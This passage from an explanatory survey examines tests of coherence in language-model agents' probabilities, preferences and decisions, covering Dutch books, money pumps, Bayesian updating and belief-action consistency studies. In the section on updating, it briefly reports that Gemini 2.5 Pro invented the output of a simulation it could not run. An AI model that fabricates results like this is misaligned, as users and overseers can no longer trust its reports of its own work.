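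An agent can also fail because it has the goal wrong, even if it knows how the pieces move. In another game, Opus 4.8's programs repeatedly reproduced the observed moves exactly, but the agent had never seen a level end, so it had to guess what would count as winning. It made long plans for several guessed goals and spent 314 actions without finishing a level. Across the three conditions with programs, the programs also predicted none of the 22 deaths that the researchers could check, including under automatic repair.

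A tester can get stronger evidence that an agent has learned the rules by changing the goal after it has won. The theorem from Richens and colleagues applies to agents that are competent at many goals, whereas each level of a game has only one. The tester could keep the rules, move the target and limit the agent's exploration to a few actions, or ask it to predict the results of moves it never tried. WorldTest, a benchmark that Lehmann and colleagues discuss, similarly lets an agent explore without any reward and then gives it separate tests of prediction and planning. An agent that remembers only a winning route should do little better on these tests than one that has never played.

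## Testing stated probabilities and preferences for sure losses

An agent that has worked out the rules of a booking site still has to plan around things it can't find out, such as whether a fare will rise before Friday. A tester can ask the agent how likely a rise is. The answer is an *elicited belief*, and nobody can judge its accuracy before Friday. But if the agent gives probabilities for several related events, the tester can check immediately whether they are consistent with each other.

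### Prices that guarantee a loss

Stated probabilities are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of probability:

P(A) ≥ 0

P(S) = 1, if S is certain to happen

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both happen

Suppose the agent says in one conversation that the fare has a 60% chance of rising, and in another that it has a 50% chance of not rising. The axioms require these probabilities to add up to 100%. If the agent treats its probabilities as fair prices, it will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the fare rises, and 50p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't. Together the bets cost £1.10 and return exactly £1, so the agent loses 10p whether or not the fare rises. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own probabilities but certain to lose money together. If the two probabilities had added up to 90%, a bookmaker could have made the same profit by buying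 both bets from the agent.

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution fits them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model whose answers allow no Dutch book would therefore pass every other test of probabilistic coherence on the same answers. The tester needs to know how the events are logically related, but not which of them will happen.

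### The largest guaranteed profit

To measure incoherence, Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, compute the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee. They divide the possibilities into the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let bᵢ be the bookmaker's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. The guaranteed profit is

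max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The bookmaker chooses stakes, totaling at most one unit, that maximize the profit in the worst outcome. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The maximum worst-case profit is also the smallest ε for which changing each probability by at most ε could make the whole set coherent.

In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a bet on each range and sell a bet on the two together. With stakes of one unit, the results are:

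| Bet | Return in lower range | Return in upper range | Return in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "lower" at 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Buy "upper" at 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sell "either" at 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The total stake is limited to one unit, so the bookmaker stakes a third of a unit on each bet and makes about 0.0111 in every outcome. Raising the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the inconsistency.

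### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-days (one stock on one trading date) from late 2025. For each, they showed models the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models estimated the probability of each event in a separate session.

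None of the fifteen models was fully coherent. They included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are slightly behind the best models of late 2026. The lowest mean profit was 0.002, for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the highest was 0.199, for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

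Accuracy varied much less. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. One reason for the narrow range is that next-day returns are very hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would score about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. Another reason is that the Brier score averages over all 14 answers, so an error of 0.2 in one answer adds only about 0.003 to the score, while the profit depends on the most exploitable group of answers. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

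The study collected 365,100 answers, of which 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B. The findings about the effects of wording therefore depend on that one model, which had seemed unusually coherent in early trials.

GPT-OSS-120B was less coherent when questions linked two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock separately and then about all 16 combinations of their ranges. Adding the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, which was more than the model's original score. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were related. The sets with more closely related questions still gave higher profits, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

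Irrelevant remarks had larger effects, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. In one condition, the person asking added that their phone battery was at 70%. In another, they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such an anchor could cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards the same number. For example, if a model would otherwise assign 30% to an event and 70% to its opposite, a pull halfway towards 70% would change these to 50% and 70%, which add up to 120%.

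Relevant information didn't always help either. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made the model more coherent, but telling it to count these frequencies itself and then adjust them made it much less coherent. Naming the company and adding a news headline also made it less coherent. An agent reads many headlines and stray remarks while working, so a tester who uses only prompts without them may overestimate its coherence.

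### Why separate sessions matter

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. With the whole set in its context, the model could make the numbers add up, so a single session may test little more than arithmetic. In separate sessions, its answers fit together only if it assesses the stock the same way each time, which makes separate sessions a test of global coherence.

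Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other future events. They looked for three faults: giving different probabilities for the same event when it is reworded, giving probabilities for mutually exclusive and exhaustive events that don't add up to 1, and giving an event a higher probability than another event it implies. Across separate conversations, more than half of the scenarios had violations for most combinations of model and fault. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The sample has only ten scenarios for each fault, and the violation rates don't measure how large the violations were.

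Consistency matters for agents both within a session and across sessions. An agent that keeps its earlier forecasts in the prompt can stay consistent with them. But if the harness drops them when it shortens the history, or if several copies of the model work on the same task, the answers effectively come from separate sessions. The agent could then decide in one session to buy a ticket now because the fare will probably rise, and in another to wait because it probably won't.

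### Earlier tests, and whether they predict accuracy

Researchers had documented incoherent probabilities in older models. In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

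The models' errors resembled those of people. The first sum tends to be near zero, while the second tends to be positive. Pulling every answer towards 50% would have this effect. For example, if the pull turns each probability p into 0.8p + 0.1, the added 0.1 terms cancel in the first sum but leave 0.1 in the second. This pull cannot explain the stock example above, where the error has the opposite sign. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was perfectly coherent.

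In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasters' incoherence is related to their accuracy. They applied ten checks to questions from prediction markets and questions they generated from news articles. The table gives results for four of the checks. A positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed each check on the market questions.

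| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Same answer when reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |

A violation counts as a failure if it is at least as bad as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Paleka and colleagues use a different betting market from Andrews and Sarkar, in which errors near 0% and 100% count for more. By Andrews and Sarkar's measure, answers of 50% and 60% are as incoherent as answers of 89% and 1%, because each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%. By Paleka and colleagues' measure, the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. Penalizing the second pair more seems right for an agent that has to avoid rare disasters, since it matters a lot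 whether the chance of one is 1% or 11%.

Of the checks in the table, the conditional check correlates best with accuracy, while the negation check correlates poorly on news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Making a given model more consistent therefore might not make it more accurate.

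### Coherence when the evidence changes

A model can give coherent answers at every moment and still allow a Dutch book over time. Suppose an agent thinks a fare has a 60% chance of rising. It is about to check another site, which it thinks is equally likely to show a sale or not. It will lower its probability to 40% if there is a sale and stay at 60% if there isn't. Its future probabilities average 50%, which doesn't match its present 60%.

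A bookmaker who knows this sells the agent a bet that pays £1 if the fare rises, for 60p, and buys it back after the check at the agent's new price. The agent loses 20p if there is a sale and nothing otherwise. The bookmaker also offers a side bet at even odds, which wins the agent 10p if there is a sale and loses it 10p if there isn't. The agent considers every bet fair when it accepts it, but it loses 10p in total whether or not there is a sale. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* that a bookmaker can be sure of taking up to D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth, where D is the gap between the present forecast and the expected future one. Here D is 0.1, so the share is about 9%.

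Reason and colleagues ran their experiments on statistical models rather than language-model agents. Incoherence often changed which data a model chose to collect next, but how much harm this did depended mainly on the model's accuracy. They therefore treat incoherence as a warning that decisions may be affected, which is a sensible way to interpret it in language models too.

Exact updating by Bayes' rule prevents this kind of loss. Filbry and colleagues tested whether models update this way by having them identify a protein in an invented world from a series of experiments. The models had the starting probabilities and the likelihood of each result for each protein. Without written reasoning, they ended up giving the true protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal updater would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal updater in the simple worlds. In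 harder worlds that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly but then made up the output of a simulation it could not run. With access to Python, it wrote the simulation and performed about as well as the ideal updater.

### Three flights and a money pump

Preferences that form a cycle can also guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent prefers the morning flight to the midday flight, the midday flight to the evening flight, and the evening flight to the morning flight. It starts with a ticket for the evening flight. A trader offers it three swaps in turn for £1 each: evening for midday, midday for morning, and morning for evening. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with its original ticket and £3 less. This is a *money pump*, and the trader can repeat it until the agent runs out of money.

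In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that next-word predictors must be vulnerable to both Dutch books and money pumps. Suppose a model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about the chances of two mutually exclusive events, A and B.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
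| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but if the model always outputs its most likely answer, it will give 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses agree on 30% for "A or B". If each bet pays £100, the model would buy bets on A and B for a total of £70, sell a bet on "A or B" for £30, and lose £40 whatever happened. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which is coherent.

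The money pump works in the same way. If the model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Elections can produce the same cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Goldstein argues that the model becomes even less coherent if it samples its answers instead of always giving the most likely one.

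The argument shows that these systems can be incoherent, but "never" is too strong. The argument works only if the model is uncertain about which answer comes next. If hypothesis 1 had a probability of 0.6, the model's most likely answers would be 30%, 40% and 70%, which are coherent. Goldstein replies that prediction training favours spread-out probabilities, because text about any topic varies. He also assumes that the model's token probabilities respect the logical relations between questions, and that incoherence arises only when the model turns those probabilities into answers.

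Andrews and Sarkar's data suggest that GPT-OSS-120B violates the assumption that its probabilities respect logic. If a model sampled from the three hypotheses above, the average of many answers would approach 21%, 25% and 46%, so averaging would remove the incoherence. But GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of questions, and averaging reduced its incoherence only modestly.

A chain of thought weakens Goldstein's argument further, because a model can write down several hypotheses and average them before it states a probability. It can then put almost all its next-token probability on "21%". Goldstein rejects the possibility that an earlier part of the computation averages the hypotheses, because training penalises extreme token probabilities. But text in which someone has just calculated 21% nearly always continues with 21%, so an extreme probability is also the best prediction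 there. The model may still be incoherent across sessions if it weighs the hypotheses differently each time, but this is a practical difficulty rather than an inevitable result of the architecture.

Reinforcement learning removes another part of the argument because it rewards a model for its results instead of for matching text. Goldstein expects spread-out probabilities because of the text-prediction objective. He mentions reinforcement learning only in a footnote, where he calls it irrelevant because the model still outputs token probabilities. If developers reward forecasts by their Brier score, the best policy in the example is to say 21% for A every time. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which training on forecasting outcomes also reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks, though consistency was not part of the reward. Reinforcement learning on other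 tasks, such as programming, may not have this effect.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a narrower argument that fits the evidence better. A body of text like Andreas's toy encyclopedia could have two equally common kinds of author, one asserting a claim and the other denying it, who tend to write in different styles. A perfect predictor of this text would give the claim a probability of, say, 80% when a question is in the first style and 20% when it is in the second. A trader could buy a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true for 20p, sell it for 80p, and keep 60p whether or not the claim is true. More text or a larger model wouldn't remove the inconsistency, because the predictor already predicts the text perfectly.

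The predictor has made no mistake in probability, since style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy answers that a user's choice of format is not evidence of whether the claim is true. That holds for a switch from a sentence to a table, but not for every change of wording. A question full of technical terms, for example, may indicate that the person asking already knows something relevant. A tester should vary only features that carry no such information.

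Goldstein grants that a model can avoid these losses within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers. An agent whose harness kept a record of its trades could also detect that it had already owned the evening ticket. This might limit his suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system.

### How coherent are models' preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested for cycles directly. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which the model preferred. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. Then they fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers:

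P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The better this formula fits, the closer the choices are to a single ranking with some noise. The fit improved with model size, and among the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

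Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed set of choices and that real preferences should extend to new cases. If an agent prefers seat 15C to a voucher, it should also prefer the same seat with extra legroom to the voucher. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed the test for a given outcome and alternative if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

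On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 80.1%. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6% and that of GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, from 25.3% to 58.2%. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 mini beat the full model with and without reasoning, which is evidence that coherence doesn't simply grow with size. But developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

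These results are less damaging than they look. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. If the rate at which a model chooses an outcome falls from 90% to 85%, the test counts a failure, but the model still usually chooses that outcome. A money pump needs a cycle of preferences, which requires the rate to fall from above 50% to below it. Chance may also cause some failures, since a rate estimated from 20 independent choices can be off by about 11 points. But most models chose so consistently that noise probably explains only part of the result.

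The test can also be too lenient, because a model whose choices don't respond to the improvements has a flat curve and passes. Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat, and with reasoning it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable trend, at 58%. Its high score may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. Counting how often the models' majority choices form a cycle, for both close and distant alternatives, would allow a fairer comparison with Mazeika and colleagues' result.

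An agent's purchases under different budgets can also be tested for consistency. If it buys bundle X when it could have afforded Y, it shouldn't later buy Y when X costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices can come from maximising some utility function if and only if they contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of other bundles. Andrews cites an experiment by Chen and co-authors (2023) in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of this consistency, higher than people did. But the experiment involved only two goods and few budgets, so contradictions had few chances to appear.

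### What a sure loss proves

A common objection to Dutch books is that an agent with incoherent forecasts, such as one that books travel, may never bet. The usual reply, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, is that the bets only reveal a fault the agent has whether or not it bets. An agent values the same returns inconsistently if it would pay a total of 78p for two separate bets but 82p for a single bet with exactly the same returns.

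The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent can consider each bet fair without considering the whole package fair. It may notice that a series of trades is leading to a loss and refuse the next one. This is a good reason not to predict that an incoherent agent will lose all its money. The objection is weaker when the trades take place in separate sessions, because no single session includes the whole series.

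The axioms can also be defended in terms of accuracy rather than betting. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible outcome. With answers of 60% for a fare rise and 50% for no rise, the squared errors add up to 0.41 if the fare rises and 0.61 if it doesn't. Answers of 55% and 45% reduce these totals to 0.405 and 0.605.

The improvement is certain but very small. In the stock example, the nearest coherent answers would reduce the total squared error across three questions by only 0.0004. Incoherence this small is useful evidence that a model lacks a single consistent view of the stock, but correcting it would hardly improve the model's forecasts. It also doesn't show whether an agent acts on the probabilities it states.

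### Training on coherence

Developers could use the guaranteed profit as a training signal, because they can calculate it without knowing how the events turn out. Andrews proposes penalising a model in proportion to the profit its answers allow. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for its answers to a whole group of related questions, in the hope that it will learn to consider the related events even when a user asks about only one. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role for every question in a group, because it is unclear whether its probabilities should agree when it plays different characters.

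A simpler approach is to correct the answers afterwards. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusts its answers until they satisfy a chosen consistency check. The adjusted answers were more consistent on that check, but not reliably so on others, and they weren't reliably more accurate.

Dragonevskiy trained small open models against an opponent that searches for profitable bets. This cut the opponent's profit on negated questions about a hundredfold and improved coherence on a more complex pattern left out of the training. However, in half the runs, the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration (events given a probability of 70% should happen about 70% of the time) prevented this without reducing accuracy on other tasks. But in a model with 7 billion parameters, almost perfect coherence came with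 almost total confidence on most questions.

Training on coherence alone might produce a model that passes the checks but forecasts badly. A model that assigns 50% to every statement passes the negation and rewording checks, though it fails the conditional check, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. A model that is certain of one complete course of events passes every check, even if it is wrong. An agent that is sure the fare will fall on Thursday can give coherent answers about Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and advise every customer to wait while the price goes up. Only scoring forecasts against what happens penalises such errors, so developers who train on coherence also need questions whose outcomes they know.

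## Testing whether decisions fit stated beliefs

An agent can state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts. For example, it might put the chance of a fare rise at 80% and still wait to buy. Whether that is a fault depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose, so a tester has to judge its decisions against both its beliefs and its aims.

### Expected utility and a kidney test

The standard rule is to maximise *expected utility*. For each action, the agent values every possible result, weights each value by how likely it thinks the result is, and adds them up. It then picks the action a with the highest total:

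Σ P(θ | x) u(a, θ), summed over every possible θ

Here x is the evidence, θ is the unknown fact, and u(a, θ) is the value of taking action a when θ is the case.

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. Screening a healthy patient costs 1, and failing to screen a sick one costs 2. If p is the probability of disease, then

expected cost of screening = (1 − p) × 1

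expected cost of not screening = p × 2

The two are equal at p = 1/3, so the agent should screen when the probability is above one third. At 40%, screening costs 0.6 and not screening costs 0.8. At 30%, the costs are 0.7 and 0.6. In general,

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

When the prompt states both costs, a tester can check every decision against the model's stated probability. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* for six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, using 200 cases from 20 datasets. Each model gave a probability and a decision in the same response. Without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the probability, compared with the half expected from flipping a coin. With written reasoning, three of the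 models contradicted their own probabilities in 5% to 8% of cases, and the smaller ones did so in at least 15%.

The models also changed their probabilities when they saw the penalties for mistakes. When they answered without reasoning, the change was typically 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. This is a separate fault, because the penalty for a mistake is not evidence about whether the patient is ill. Training the models on their own earlier probabilities, paired with the decisions those probabilities required, reduced both faults. But when the prompt described the penalties in a way unlike anything in training, models trained to answer without reasoning still made the wrong decision 16% to 43% of the time.

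### Why a single odd choice proves little

Usually nobody tells the agent how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose it puts the chance of kidney disease at 20% and recommends screening. That recommendation is wrong if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, but right if it is more than four times as bad. The agent may also believe the chance is 40% and have misreported it. A single choice therefore rarely contradicts a stated probability by itself.

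Two decisions provide more evidence than one. If an agent screens a patient it gives a 20% chance of having a disease, but not another it gives a 30% chance, no single weighting of missed cases against unnecessary screening explains both decisions. Even then, the agent may have chosen partly at random, or the second patient may have been too frail to benefit.

Asking the agent about its costs doesn't help much. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected probabilities and diagnoses from four model configurations and worked out which costs best explained each one's decisions. The fitted costs reproduced 61% to 82% of the decisions, while the models' stated costs reproduced only 24% to 60%. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match those same decisions, but the gap is large for most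 of the models.

Putting a model's own probability in the prompt raised the match to between 85% and 100%. It also changed the fitted costs, because the models became less willing to defer a diagnosis. So reminding an agent of its belief may make its decisions more coherent, but a test that includes the reminder doesn't show how the agent would act without it.

### Two conditions that need no cost ratio

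Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found two conditions that a tester can check without knowing the agent's costs. One is that the stated probability p should contain all the information about the outcome that the agent's actions reveal:

P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Once we know the probability an agent stated, its decision should give us no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose the agent states a 30% probability of disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses disease in half of them. If 45% of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with 15% of the others, its decisions depend on information that its stated probability leaves out. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate to meet this condition. If 60% of both groups were ill, the condition would hold even though 30% would be badly wrong.

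The other condition is that the agent's choices should shift with its stated probability in a consistent direction. Let qₐ(p) be how often the agent chooses action a when it states p, and let dₐ = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0) be how much more valuable that action is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Then for any p < p′,

Σ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σ qₐ(p′) dₐ, summed over the actions

Suppose the agent can diagnose disease, rule it out or defer, with d equal to 1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. When it states a low probability of disease, it chooses these 10%, 70% and 20% of the time, so the sum is 0.2. When it states a higher probability, it chooses them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time, so the sum rises to 0.55 and the condition holds. Since the tester doesn't know d, the agent passes if some values of d, not all equal, make the sum rise. This is lenient because an agent that diagnosed disease less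 often as its stated probability of disease rose would also pass.

An agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies the condition on information, so a tester needs to check both conditions. Yamin and colleagues prove that both hold exactly when the behaviour could have come from an agent that has the stated beliefs and is nearly rational, meaning that it tends towards better actions but sometimes picks others. Passing the test doesn't prove that the agent has those beliefs, and a skilled deceiver could pass.

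The proof also assumes that the agent considers a given error equally bad for every patient. An agent that considered a missed case worse in young people might fail the test because its actions revealed the patient's age. Yamin and colleagues count such information as part of the agent's belief, on the grounds that we can't tell from behaviour whether age affected the agent's belief or how bad it considered an error.

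### Heart disease, diabetes, fever and colic

One study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout in four clinical settings. Two settings used real data on heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric expert had built for fever and for colic in crying infants. Each setting had 200 cases, each repeated five times, and the language models gave probabilities and decisions in separate sessions.

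All 16 combinations of model and setting failed a statistical test of the information condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers used the stated probability alone, and then the probability and the action together, to predict who was ill. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the mean squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
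| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The stronger models' violations were small except on heart disease. But small violations don't always show that a model reports its beliefs well, because if a model defers in almost every case, its actions reveal almost nothing about its beliefs. The study of costs found that models deferred this often in some of the same settings.

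The condition on direction did better. It clearly held in nine combinations, was borderline in six, and failed only for Llama on fever, by 0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Updating on evidence and betting on forecasts

An agent's beliefs also have to change as evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a disease D after new evidence E:

P(D | E) = P(E | D) P(D) / [ P(E | D) P(D) + P(E | not D) P(not D) ]

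If a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and a test result occurs in 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, that result raises the probability of disease to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56%.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 767 diabetes records. They showed each model some of a patient's measurements and recorded its probability of diabetes before and after revealing the rest. The mean squared gap between the second probability and the one Bayes' rule required ranged from 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points) to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 50 points). For every model except GPT-4o, the second probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first.

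This is weaker evidence about belief than it seems, because Pal and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, T or F, and used the probability of T as the belief. A model that considers diabetes 60% likely might answer T nearly every time, which would put the probability of T near 100%. A gap also doesn't show whether the model updated badly or misjudged how likely the measurements were. Filbry and colleagues let models reason before stating a number, and found that one model matched an ideal updater in simple worlds.

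Pal and colleagues also had the models bet on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model first gave a probability, then saw the market price in a separate prompt and bet up to $100. If it believed an event was 60% likely and the market price implied 45%, it should have bet on "yes". The models bet on the side favoured by their own probabilities at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time.

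Most of the models understood the task, as six of the seven always chose the better side when they bet on a fair coin at prices of 25% and 75%. But the market prompt included an instruction to form a fresh estimate after seeing the price, so an earlier estimate close to the price could easily move to the other side of it. The market prompt that Pal and colleagues print also has one worked example, a bet on "yes", while the coin prompt has one for each side. Some models may have copied the "yes" example, and the coin test would not have detected this.

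The way the tester measures belief can even reverse the result. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers to see whether they were more likely to keep the ones they were more confident about. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to keep those answers if confidence was measured by agreement between repeated answers (a rank correlation of 0.64), but less likely to if it was measured by token probability (−0.89).

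Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a much better fit between beliefs and decisions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could complete about half. All the models overestimated their chances, but their decisions to accept or decline were approximately rational given those estimates and some aversion to risk. GPT-4.1 still made almost no profit because its estimates were wrong. The models gave their estimates and decisions in the same conversation, which made agreement easier than in the Metaculus test.

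### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

Most of these tests treat a single answer as the agent's belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead assume that every answer imperfectly reflects a hidden number z between 0 and 1. For each case, they collected three reports of how likely an event was and 13 decisions. The prompt for one decision gave no further instructions. The prompts for the other twelve expressed four probability thresholds in three ways each. For the one-third threshold, they told the model to screen if disease was at least 33.3% likely, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered it a bet that gained 2 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 otherwise.

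Nine models answered these questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The domains were kidney screening, the results of social-science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. For each decision j, Smolin and Wilder fitted

log( P(yes) / P(no) ) = αⱼ + βⱼ log( z / (1 − z) ), with βⱼ > 0

so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. On new cases, they inferred z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the reports from the decisions.

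They scored these predictions by *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly orders two cases to which the model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of the full set of other answers. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

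High concordance can be fairly easy to achieve when cases differ a lot. A model may rank an elderly patient with high blood pressure above a healthy young one in all 16 answers without having a precise belief about either. The hidden number could also be a vague impression of how ill the patient seems. In a blog post, Wilder accepts that predictability alone isn't enough for belief and that the behaviour also has to resemble a rational agent's, a view close to interpretationism.

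The matched thresholds provide some of that evidence. The strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined in detail switched from "no" to "yes" close to the threshold in its instructions, regardless of how the prompt expressed it. A vague impression of illness would not explain this. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which could be a framing effect or risk aversion.

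### Whose belief is it?

A model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases per domain, five times per case, without asking for a number. They then sampled five probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a second experiment, answers from one run generally predicted other answers from that run better than answers from a different run did, though those usually helped too.

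A belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the run. Wilder lists several things that could hold a belief, including the base model, the model with a particular system prompt, and the model with a whole conversation. When an agent is about to pay for a flight, its belief in the current run is what matters. Someone choosing between two models would do better to average over many runs.

This complicates tests that ask for a probability in one session and a decision in another. One run might estimate the probability at 40% and report it, while another estimates it at 25% and decides not to screen. If the two are compared, the agent would appear to have acted against its belief, although neither run did so.

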